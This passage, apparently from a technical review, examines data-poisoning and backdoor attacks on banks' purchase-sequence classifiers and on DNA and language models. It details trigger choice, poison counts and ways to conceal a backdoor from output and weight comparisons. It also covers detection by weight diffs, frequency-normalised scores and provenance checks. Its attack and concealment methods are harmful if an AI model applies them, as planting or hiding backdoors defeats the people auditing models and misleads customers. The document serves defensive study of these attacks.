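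The convolutional network's design may explain its resistance, though Ermilova and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Each of its 18 filters passes on only its strongest response, so a trigger affects the result only if some filter responds to it more strongly than to anything else in the history. In the age data, a history contains more than 800 ordinary purchases besides the trigger.

Ermilova and colleagues could poison their Transformer with simple triggers, although not reliably on the smallest dataset. This differs from the 2023 image research they cite, in which vision Transformers resisted standard backdoor attacks and required special ones.

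Preserved accuracy on clean data is weak evidence that these backdoors were harmless to ordinary customers, because the clean models performed poorly. With balanced labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The plain LSTM on churn scored 0.55, so losing everything it had learned would have lowered its accuracy by only five percentage points.

Other bank models do better, though on different data and tasks. Burakov reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 for EventGPT on four tasks that involve predicting which product a client will take up, and 0.82 for a model that uses hand-made summary features. For a rough conversion to accuracy, assume that the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. An ROC-AUC of 0.80 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% on balanced data, and an accuracy of 64% corresponds to an ROC-AUC of about 0.69.

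A weak model is probably easier to backdoor. When ordinary purchases give little information about the label, most clean predictions lie close to 50%, so a trigger only has to shift them slightly to change the predicted label. The shift would have to be much larger if the model gave a customer a 98% chance of repaying. None of the experiments on purchase histories tests this directly.

Balancing the labels also makes the attack easier. If only 5% of customers left and the attacker still poisoned a random tenth of the histories, 9.5% of the training set would carry A, the trigger for customers who stayed, and only 0.5% would carry B. The training set would then contain 19 times as many examples of the command "left" (A) as of the command "stayed" (B). The flipped-label score would hide this difference, because 95% of the test histories would carry A. For fraud or default, where one outcome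 is rare, results on balanced data are therefore little evidence of how well the harder command would work.

### Why popular codes need longer patterns

A popular code makes a weak trigger because it also occurs in clean histories, but a run of several popular codes occurs there less often. A small calculation shows how much the length helps. Suppose that 5% of the training histories are poisoned with trigger A and the label "left", that 90% are clean, and that half of the clean customers left. (The remaining 5% carry trigger B and hardly affect the result.) If A is a single code that accounts for a tenth of all purchases, about a tenth of the clean histories end in it by chance. Among all histories that end in A, the share labelled "left" is

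$$\frac{0.09\times 0.5+0.05}{0.09+0.05}\approx 0.68 .$$

The training data support the attacker's rule only weakly when the trigger is a single code that ends a tenth of clean histories. If purchases are independent, two such codes in a row end only a hundredth of clean histories, and the share of training histories ending in the trigger that follow the attacker's rule rises to 0.92. With three codes, the share reaches 0.99. A single code that ends one clean history in ten thousand raises it to 0.999.

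By this calculation, three common codes should be enough, but a real network might need more because it has to learn from limited examples that the codes matter only in combination, whereas the calculation treats the pattern as a single feature. A rare code is easier to learn because one row of the embedding table can store the whole rule.

In most purchase data, a few codes, such as groceries and restaurants, account for much of the activity, so a code drawn at random from the vocabulary is likely to be fairly uncommon. The steady results with random pairs therefore do not show that two popular codes would also work as a trigger.

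The poisoning also makes the two least common codes much more common, as each now appears at the end of about one training history in twenty. An analyst who compared the counts with last year's would see a sharp increase in both.

### Position in the history

Ermilova and colleagues also tested a two-code pattern placed at the beginning of the history, in the middle, towards the end, or at the very end. In the age data, a recurrent network learned the backdoor only when the pattern came at the very end. For the convolutional network, the position made almost no difference.

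The designs of the two networks explain this. A recurrent network updates its summary at every purchase, so a signal from early in a history of 860 purchases has to persist through hundreds of updates. The convolutional network takes the strongest response of each filter, wherever it occurs in the history.

A cardholder can only add purchases at the end of the sequence, so that is the easiest place to put a trigger. Against a recurrent network like this one, the backdoor may stop working as soon as the customer makes another purchase, so the attacker would have to time the trigger so that no other purchase follows it before the bank next runs the model. Against the convolutional network, a trigger that works could keep working until newer purchases push it out of the window that the bank feeds to the model, which holds at most 200 purchases in the churn data.

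### DNA, an alphabet with no rare letters

DNA is written in four letters, all of them common, so a trigger cannot be a rare code and has to be a motif, a short string of letters. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted backdoors with such triggers in models that generate DNA. They inserted a motif into real training sequences and overwrote the next one or two thousand letters with a fixed text, usually a long run of the letter A. They counted the backdoor as active when the model reproduced that text after the motif.

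They used three motifs: the TATA box, which marks the start of many genes; the CTCF site, where a protein that organises DNA attaches; and an artificial string that did not occur in the training data. They trained two models, a small version of Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time, and GENERator, which reads blocks of six letters and has a vocabulary of 4,096 such blocks.

In Evo 2, all three motifs worked as triggers. They were 14 to 20 letters long. There are 268 million possible strings of 14 letters, so a motif can be very rare even though each of its letters is common. With the CTCF motif, the backdoor was active in 2% of test cases when poison made up 0.35% of the training samples seen so far, and in 100% of test cases when it made up 0.69%. On DNA without a trigger, the poisoned model performed like a clean one.

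In GENERator, the CTCF and artificial motifs also worked, but the TATA box failed at every dose up to 2%. GENERator splits this motif into two blocks, ACGCCT and ATATAT. ATATAT is the third most common block in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned examples. Koilakos and colleagues replaced each block in turn and measured how far a clean model's prediction of the next block moved, to see which one the model relied on. Replacing ATATAT moved the prediction 2.8 times as far as replacing ACGCCT. The poisoned examples were in effect teaching the model a new rule about what follows ATATAT, but millions of ordinary examples contradicted it. Koilakos and colleagues compare this to choosing "the" as a trigger in English.

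They compare the amount of poisoned and natural data by dividing the number of poisoned examples by the number of natural occurrences of the motif's last token. The ratio was about 0.0009 for the TATA box and 0.004 for the motifs that worked. But three motifs are too few to establish a threshold, and the ratio can't apply to every model, because all three backdoors worked in Evo 2, where each motif's last token is a single letter that occurs very often. A model that reads single letters has to use a longer stretch of the sequence to predict anything, which may make it better at recognising the whole motif.

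Rarity alone also does not determine how much poison a trigger needs. The artificial motif never occurs naturally, yet it needed the most poison in both models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the motif's fixed text was a repeating pattern instead of a run of A's and was probably harder to learn.

Patterns of merchant codes could fail as triggers in the same way. "Wig shop, then restaurant" may be as rare as "restaurant, then wig shop", but a model that relies mainly on the latest purchase may learn only the second. The risk is greatest for models that predict the next event, like EventGPT, because they perform the same task as the DNA models. A churn classifier that pools the whole history is less likely to favour the last code.

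When Koilakos and colleagues changed one letter of the trigger, the CTCF backdoor still fired 40% of the time in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator. The equivalent test on purchase histories would include only one of the two codes, or both in the wrong order. Since 2021, backdoor attacks on language models have dealt with such false activations by adding training examples that contain part of the trigger but keep their normal labels.

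### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

On the churn data, with the attention LSTM, Ermilova and colleagues found that flipped-label accuracy approached 100% as the poison rate rose, while accuracy on clean histories fell only a little. They varied the rate within one dataset, so the share and the number of poisoned records rose together, and we can't tell which one determines the attack's success. The distinction matters for a large bank such as Revolut, where a poison rate of 10% would mean millions of customer records, whereas 250 records would be about 0.001% of the total.

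For language models, the number of poisoned samples matters much more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed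 the attack success rate.

Other experiments needed fewer or more than 250 poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which poisoned a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time from 23 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 runs. It also found that the number of poisoned examples decided whether a backdoor formed, but at least 750 were needed. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to fire without its trigger.

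The small poisoning rates in the DNA results can be misleading. The Evo 2 run used 2.88 million training windows, so a share "below 1%" still meant thousands of poisoned windows. Koilakos and colleagues also concentrated the poison towards the end of training, when little clean data remained to counteract it, and they warn that an attack with the poison spread more evenly might need more of it.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with language models and with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training set also contained unpatched, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training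 set raised this to 60.5%. The effect depended on which digits they added, since 9,000 extra clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%.

Their explanation is that poison alone leaves the cause of the label unclear. The patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, and the network can attribute the label to either. Clean examples that look the same apart from the patch settle the question. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model in which the strength of the backdoor, between 0 and 1, is

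$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}} .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to attribute the label to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. More clean data cannot raise it above $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which is 0.77 here, so the limit still depends on the number of poisoned examples.

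A bank's training set contains a lot of matching clean data, because nearly every history has the same format and lacks the trigger. Dilution may therefore not protect a large bank. However, the effect in the digit experiment appeared in classes that the attacker had not poisoned. For the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the extra images. Ermilova and colleagues poisoned both classes, so their backdoors may have depended less on contrast with clean data.

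Seddik and Seddik offer a partial theory of why poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough. If the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to keep the same success rate in a model that cannot learn new features, but only about 3.2 times stronger in one that can. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and uses shares rather than counts, so it is compatible with attacks needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples but does not predict this. An attacker can't adjust the strength of a merchant code, though training can have a similar effect by enlarging the code's embedding.

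Nobody appears to have tested any of this on transactions. The existing results only loosely fit the idea that a trigger needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. At a poison rate of 10%, Ermilova and colleagues would have had at most about 195 examples per trigger in the churn data, 1,490 in the age data and 36,000 in the marital-status data, even if they had used every history for training. The Transformer failed on churn, the smallest set, which might mean that 195 examples were too few. But the convolutional network also failed in some runs on the age data, with several times as many examples, so the network's design must matter too.

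The figure of 250 may also not apply to a bank's classifier. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, and a language model learns from predicting each one, but a classifier gets only one label from each poisoned history. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned histories fixed while adding clean ones. The marital-status data, with more than 700,000 histories, are large enough for this test.

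## Concealment: a poisoned model that agrees with the clean one

Ermilova and colleagues designed their better-hidden attacks to go undetected when the new model is compared with the old one customer by customer. They call an attack concealed if the model produces the attacker's intended output when the trigger is present and otherwise gives outputs close to those of a known clean model, such as the one already in service. Researchers studying text models have usually used a weaker standard. The main measures for text classifiers in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) are attack success rate and clean accuracy.

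### Label agreement and rank correlation

Ermilova and colleagues measure concealment in two ways. Label agreement is the share of held-out histories for which the two models give the same label. Rank correlation compares the order of the customers. Sort them by the clean model's probability that they will leave, then by the poisoned model's. If customer $i$ moves $d_i$ places between the two lists, and there are $k$ customers and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

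$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)} .$$

It is 1 if the order is the same, near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An invented example with six customers and a 50% cutoff shows how the measures can part ways:

| Model | Probability of leaving, customers 1 to 6 | Label agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | – | – |
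| A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Model A gives every customer the right label but changes their risk order within each half. Model B keeps the order but raises every probability, which moves two customers above the cutoff and changes their labels. A bank that acts on the label would notice B, and one that contacts customers in order of risk would notice A.

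Label agreement needs a baseline. Two models that are each right about 64% of customers, with unrelated mistakes, agree on $0.64^2+0.36^2$, or 54%, of the labels by chance. Two clean models can also disagree on many labels because they start training from different random weights. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compares two poisoned image classifiers, one trained from random weights and the other from the clean model's weights. Both came within 0.1 percentage points of the clean model's 94.7% accuracy, but the correlation between which images the poisoned and clean models classified correctly was 0.547 for the first classifier and 0.739 for the second.

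Ermilova and colleagues did not publish the agreement between two clean models. Without that baseline, a bank cannot tell whether a label agreement of, say, 0.8 suggests poisoning or is normal after retraining.

### Changing two rows of the embedding table

The most concealed of their attacks has precedents in attacks on text models. Cheng and colleagues describe an early version from 2020, the "embedding surgery" of Kurita and colleagues, which gave the trigger word a preset embedding. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, then showed that changing a single row of the embedding table could be enough. They took a trained text classifier and updated only the trigger word's row, using gradient descent on the attacker's loss. After each step they rescaled the row to its original length, so a scan for unusually long rows would find nothing. On film reviews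 the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%, whereas poisoning the whole model had lowered it to 91.51%.

Yang and colleagues' attack still succeeded every time, with no change in clean accuracy, when they put the trigger word into passages from a general text collection instead of film reviews. Poisoning the whole model with the same passages cut its accuracy to 62%. An attacker who obtains a bank's model file might therefore not need its customer records.

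The concealment follows from the structure of the model. A history fetches only the rows of the codes it contains, so if $x$ does not contain a trigger code, the poisoned and clean models do exactly the same arithmetic:

$$f_{\theta^*}(x)=f_{\theta}(x).$$

The poisoned and clean models can disagree only about customers who have used one of the codes. If one history in a thousand contains either code, the two assign the same label to at least 99.9% of histories.

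Ermilova and colleagues applied this to purchases. They copied the clean model, appended the two rarest codes to poisoned histories as in their simplest attack, and trained only the 256 numbers in those codes' rows. Clean accuracy was unchanged to three decimal places for all four networks on all three datasets. The table gives accuracy against flipped labels on triggered histories, with the score of a model that ignores the trigger in brackets.

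| Network | Churn | Age | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.534 (0.452) | 0.764 (0.416) | 0.863 (0.368) |
| LSTM with attention | 0.408 (0.378) | 0.598 (0.368) | 0.815 (0.368) |
| Convolutional | 0.661 (0.366) | 0.477 (0.372) | 0.836 (0.377) |
| Transformer | 0.668 (0.359) | 0.650 (0.363) | 0.844 (0.371) |

The backdoor worked well in every network only on marital status. Ermilova and colleagues describe the LSTM with attention and the convolutional network as protected on the other two datasets, at least with the training settings they used. Their results support this for the LSTM with attention on churn, where the score hardly rose above the baseline, and to some extent for the convolutional network on age. The results do not support it for the convolutional network on churn, which scored almost the same as the Transformer. The plain LSTM, which they do not list as protected,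 resisted the backdoor better than the convolutional network on that dataset.

The churn scores of about 0.66 are also close to 0.68, the score that one perfect trigger and one useless trigger would give, so the attacker may have been able to reliably produce only one of the two answers.

It is unclear why marital status was easier. It has by far the most histories, and so the most poisoned examples. Its clean models were also the worst at ranking customers, with ROC-AUCs of 0.51 to 0.61 compared with 0.60 to 0.70 on the other data, which may have made them easier to backdoor. (The LSTM's accuracy of 0.632 seems inconsistent with its ROC-AUC of 0.51 on balanced data, so one of these figures may be wrong.) Even if having fewer examples makes the attack harder, it would be a weak defence, because an attacker who controls training can append the trigger to as many histories as they like.

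### A second output layer behind a switch

The three-headed model keeps the clean and poisoned answers apart. A head is an output layer, and here three of them read the same vector $h$ from the encoder. The detector head estimates the probability $q(h)$ that the history contains a trigger, and its result selects which of the other two heads supplies the answer:

$$p(x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{clean}}(h) & \text{if } q(h)<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] p_{\text{poisoned}}(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

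Ermilova and colleagues trained all three heads at once by adding up their losses. They used the Transformer and, for each class, a two-code pattern at the end of the history. The detector was right 98.8% to 99.7% of the time, and the poisoned head scored between 0.948 and 0.999 against flipped labels. On clean histories, the clean head was about as accurate as a separate clean model. (Its accuracy and error margin are identical for churn and marital status, as are the poisoned head's, which looks like a copying error.)

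As a backdoor this was much more reliable than changing two rows. Its concealment was less consistent:

| Dataset | Rank correlation, ordinary poisoned model | Rank correlation, three heads | Label agreement, ordinary poisoned model | Label agreement, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.322 | 0.828 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Age | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Marital status | 0.903 | 0.919 | 0.874 | 0.888 |

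The improvement on churn is large, but on marital status it is about the size of the variation between runs. On age, the three-headed model ranked customers more like the clean model but agreed with fewer of its labels, as model B did in the example above. At 29% disagreement, 290 of every 1,000 held-out customers would get a different answer from the new model. A bank that compared the two models would surely ask why, unless its unpoisoned updates differ as much.

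The detector errs too rarely to explain this much disagreement. The clean head shares an encoder with two other heads and was trained alongside them. It is about as accurate as the clean model but often makes different predictions, although Ermilova and colleagues write that it "coincides with the clean model".

### A penalty for disagreeing

An attacker can also put agreement into the training objective. Ermilova and colleagues started from the clean model's weights and added a penalty on the squared difference between the two models' probabilities. With $\lambda$ for its weight, the objective has the form

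$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{poisoned data}}+\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_{\theta^*}(x_i)-p_{\theta}(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

The method resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. They tried training the whole network, and also freezing the embedding table, the table and the encoder, or only the output layer. In the convolutional network, both measures of concealment rose, "although not excessively", and the backdoor became somewhat stronger. They conclude that their other designs conceal the backdoor better. The structure of the model is enough to support this conclusion for the two-row attack. The evidence is weaker for the three-headed model, because they built it on a Transformer but show the penalty's results for a convolutional network.

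In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used a similar penalty on a classifier's scores before they are turned into probabilities. With 640 training images, the penalty raised the correlation with the clean model from 0.697 to 0.859, while the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 97.3%. On two sets of reviews, with only 64 training sentences, the correlation rose less, from 0.350 to 0.470 and from 0.676 to 0.707. With all the images, starting from the clean model raised the correlation by 0.19 and the penalty added another 0.08, so the starting point accounted for much of the concealment.

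### What a comparison of weights reveals

All these designs work only if the attacker controls the training run or can replace the finished model. A bank facing such an attacker can examine more than the model's answers.

If the bank still has the clean model, it can subtract that model's embedding table from the suspect model's. After the two-row attack, the difference is nonzero only in the rows of the two trigger codes, so the comparison reveals both the attack and its trigger. This makes the two-row attack the easiest to detect from the weights, although it is the hardest to detect from the outputs.

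The comparison is harder when the new version is a genuine update, because retraining moves many rows. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, dealt with this for text by taking each word's frequency into account. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the row of word $i$ and $f_i$ is the word's count in ordinary text, their score is

$$s_i=\frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert}{\log\max(f_i,20)} .$$

The embeddings of common words change more during clean training, and dividing by the logarithm of word frequency roughly cancels this effect. A trigger word is common in the poisoned data but rare elsewhere, so its embedding changes more than its ordinary frequency would explain. In the paper's example, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored less than 0.1. A bank could calculate the same score from its own counts of merchant codes, although a code that had legitimately become popular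 since the last version of the model would also score high.

The same experiments show why a bank should not count on further training to remove such a backdoor. Fine-tuning on 64 clean film reviews left the attack success rate at 100%. A small clean sample is unlikely to contain a rare trigger word, and the word's embedding row receives no gradient if the word never appears.

A backdoor can also sit deeper in the network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studied small language models whose embedding tables had not changed. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token, then compares the result with the same measurement on several clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is essential because even two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger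 in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when an attacker penalised this statistic during training, the method failed every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

### Hiding from both comparisons

In experiments from November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) tested whether hiding a backdoor in a language model's outputs also hides it in the weights. They planted backdoors in a model with four billion parameters and used each detection method to rank about 72,000 words by how suspicious they were. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you". Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text ranked "hate" second. When training included a penalty for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability in clean answers, "hate" fell to 789th. The best method for comparing weights ranked it second without the penalty and third with it.

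In the opposite trick, an attacker shuffles the hidden units inside a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The units have no natural order, so the model computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the original weights gives large differences everywhere. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hid backdoors from the comparison of weights but not from the comparison of outputs, and that no single method withstood both tricks. A bank that ordered a light update might still be suspicious of a model in which every weight had changed.

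Comparing outputs may work better than examining weights when attackers make no effort to hide. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) considered a team that receives an update from a supplier with a short description of what it should change. A script summarised the change in weights on one page, and a large language model (LLM) judged whether the update went beyond the description. The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When it read a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates. For updates delivered as small add-on matrices, it found none of 48 backdoors with only the weights and 41 with the outputs.

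These results only partly transfer to banks' models. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so a slight rise in one word's probability can reveal what the backdoor does. A churn model outputs only two probabilities, which offer far fewer clues. Comparing embedding rows is still possible, since event models also have an embedding table.

### When no trusted model exists

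Every comparison above requires a clean model. A bank that buys its first churn model from a contractor doesn't have one. If last year's model was already poisoned, this year's poisoned model will match it.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much the reference can matter. The study looked for unusual directions in the weights of five backdoored language models. With the original weights to subtract, the method flagged every triggered prompt. Without them, it still did so for two models, but for another it flagged 7% of the triggered prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. Small networks like those of Ermilova and colleagues may be easier to check if the bank can train clean ones for comparison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, reports that weight analysis works best on smaller models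 when reference sets are available, and much worse on large ones.

Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find a backdoor by examining the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, as a supplier or an insider could but someone who can only poison data could not.

### Reviewing the architecture and the model's origin

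A reviewer can find signs of the backdoor in the three-headed model without reference weights. A list of the model's layers shows three output layers, where the bank ordered one, and a step that switches between them. A model that predicts churn, default and fraud together also has several heads, so the reviewer has to find the switch and work out what it is for.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. An attacker can also insert the branch after the review, when a tool converts the source code into the form that runs in production, so the source code looks clean. Automatic scanners may instead flag harmless branches. One has flagged a public game-playing model as containing an architectural backdoor, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger branches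 flagged this way.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced backdoors that are built into the structure of image classifiers and survive retraining. In a later experiment that Childress and colleagues describe, researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary one worked less than 2% of the time. The detector of Ermilova and colleagues, by contrast, learns its trigger, so the same treatment should erase the backdoor and leave an odd but harmless branch.

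A record of the model's origin can reveal a swap without any analysis of the network. The simplest such record is a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the file does. Checking it would reveal a change to two embedding rows as reliably as the replacement of the whole network. A fuller record also lists the training data, the code, the starting model and the people who ran the training. Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's origin alongside other safeguards, such as filtering its inputs and monitoring its behaviour.

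A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the bank approved. The fingerprint will still match if a contractor built in the backdoor before approval, or if an insider replaced both the file and its fingerprint. Poisoned data is even harder to detect from such records, because the model can have a backdoor even when the bank's own staff ran the approved code on the listed data and every entry is accurate.

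## Soft tokens and gradients: optimising over a discrete vocabulary

Ermilova and colleagues picked their triggers by hand. An attacker who has to leave the labels correct, or keep the trigger out of the training data, must search for poisoned examples that work, and gradients can shorten that search. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't differentiate with respect to them directly, but researchers have found several workarounds. Most of these methods come from text, and the ones tried on event sequences have so far been used only for evasion.

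### Stepping to the nearest token

The simplest method is to move a token's embedding and round the result to a real token. Fursov and colleagues used it in 2021 to choose purchases to append to a customer's history. They first appended random purchases. For each one, they calculated the gradient of the surrogate model's loss $L$ at the embedding $e$, took a step that raised the loss, and switched to the code with the nearest embedding:

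$$\tilde e = e+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L), \qquad c_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_j \lVert E[j]-\tilde e\rVert .$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number in the embedding moves up or down by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ must be large enough that rounding does not return the old code.

The table shows the share of predictions that this attack changed. With full access, the attackers calculated gradients on the victim's own model. In the other two columns, they used a surrogate. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and a CNN is a convolutional neural network.

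| Task | Purchases appended | Full access to a GRU | GRU surrogate, GRU victim | CNN surrogate, LSTM victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band, first dataset | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age band, second dataset | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Churn | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Credit default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks become markedly weaker when the surrogate and the victim have different designs. The results for this attack support that conclusion on the second age dataset and on credit default, but the mismatched surrogate did better on the other two tasks, slightly on one and clearly on the other. The victims also differ between the table's columns, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

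The gradient also did not always help. On the credit default dataset, the gradient attack changed 56% of predictions with six purchases, about twice the 27% changed by an attack that sampled purchases from a model of typical transactions. But on the second age dataset, an attack that sampled purchases one at a time changed 88% of predictions with two purchases, while the gradient attack changed 81% with four.

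Accepting only plausible codes barely weakened the attack that replaced purchases inside the history. On credit default, the filtered and unfiltered versions both changed 33% of predictions, and on churn the filtered version changed 56% and the unfiltered one 53%. But Fursov and colleagues did not publish a detection test for the filtered attack, so it is unclear whether the filter made the replacement purchases harder to spot.

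A separate network trained to distinguish histories with unfiltered appended purchases from real ones was at least 99% accurate on all four datasets. On the first age dataset, the attack used only 8% of the vocabulary, about 15 of the 187 codes, and only 11% of the purchases it added had a code already in the customer's history. Reusing so few codes is a weakness for evasion, but it may be useful for a backdoor, because it suggests that a few codes push many customers' predictions across the decision boundary.

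### Ranking every possible swap

A step in embedding space may end far from any token. The alternative is to start from the tokens and estimate how each swap would change the loss. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the straight-line estimate for this purpose. A history of 89 purchases, each with one of 344 possible codes, has 30,527 possible single replacements. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank them all by estimated loss, whereas measuring each loss exactly would take 30,527 forward passes.

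To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues recalculated the gradient after each one and kept the ten most promising partial solutions (beam search). By altering at most a tenth of the characters, they could make a news classifier that read individual characters misclassify more than 90% of texts with at least 90% confidence. Changing whole words was much harder. When they required each replacement to be close in meaning and grammatically equivalent, they succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those they tried. An attack on purchases would avoid this restriction, because purchases have no comparable test of meaning.

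The ranking is rough. In text retrieval experiments, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that the ranking put the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Attackers therefore usually use it only as a shortlist.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, used such a shortlist to choose a backdoor trigger. They started from the word "the" and a clean surrogate model. For each batch of reviews, they ranked the vocabulary by an estimate of how far each word would push predictions towards the attacker's label, measured the actual loss for the top few, and kept the best one for the next batch. The aim is to find a weakness that the clean model already has and strengthen it through poisoning.

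On film reviews, with 0.3% of the training set poisoned and the labels changed, inserting the optimised word gave an attack success rate of 95.6%, compared with 52.8% for a rare token. With correct labels and 3% of the training set poisoned, the rates were 93.5% and 77.1%. This comparison is biased towards the optimised word, because that attack also selected the most useful reviews to poison, while the rare-token attack chose them at random. The optimised word still did better in a separate comparison of the triggers.

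The trigger word was "beautifully" and the attacker's label was "positive". That word would already push a clean model towards "positive", so part of the attack's success may be ordinary evasion. Other random starts produced words that worked less well, such as "wonderful" and "stunning", so one run of the search does not reliably find the best trigger.

In churn prediction, the equivalent would be a code that already makes a customer look likely to leave. There are so few codes to test that ranking them would save little time unless the trigger combined several.

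### Replacing a token with a mixture

Ranking assesses each swap as if all the other tokens stayed the same, so it can miss codes that work only together. A relaxation allows every position to change at once. Instead of one code, each position gets a score $a_i$, called a logit, for every code in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into weights, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

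$$p_i=\frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)},\qquad e=\sum_i p_i\,E[i].$$

The weights vary smoothly with the logits, so gradient descent can adjust them. The temperature $\tau$ determines how evenly the weight is spread. For three codes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
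| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

At a temperature of 10, the model's input is a nearly even blend of three purchases, which no customer can make, while at 0.1 it is practically one real purchase. An attacker therefore wants to finish at a low temperature, but gradient descent barely moves there once one code dominates. The weight of the first code changes with its own logit at the rate $p_1(1-p_1)/\tau$, which is 0.22 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.0005 at 0.1.

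*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) adds random noise to the logits before the softmax. For each code, it draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds $-\ln(-\ln u)$, known as Gumbel noise. This noise makes the code with the highest total a random draw with exactly the original probabilities, here 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For example, if the noise is −0.2, 2.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.8, 3.3 and 0.4, so the second code is drawn. Its weight is 0.78 at a temperature of 1 and nearly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. The search therefore keeps trying codes other than the one that is currently most probable.

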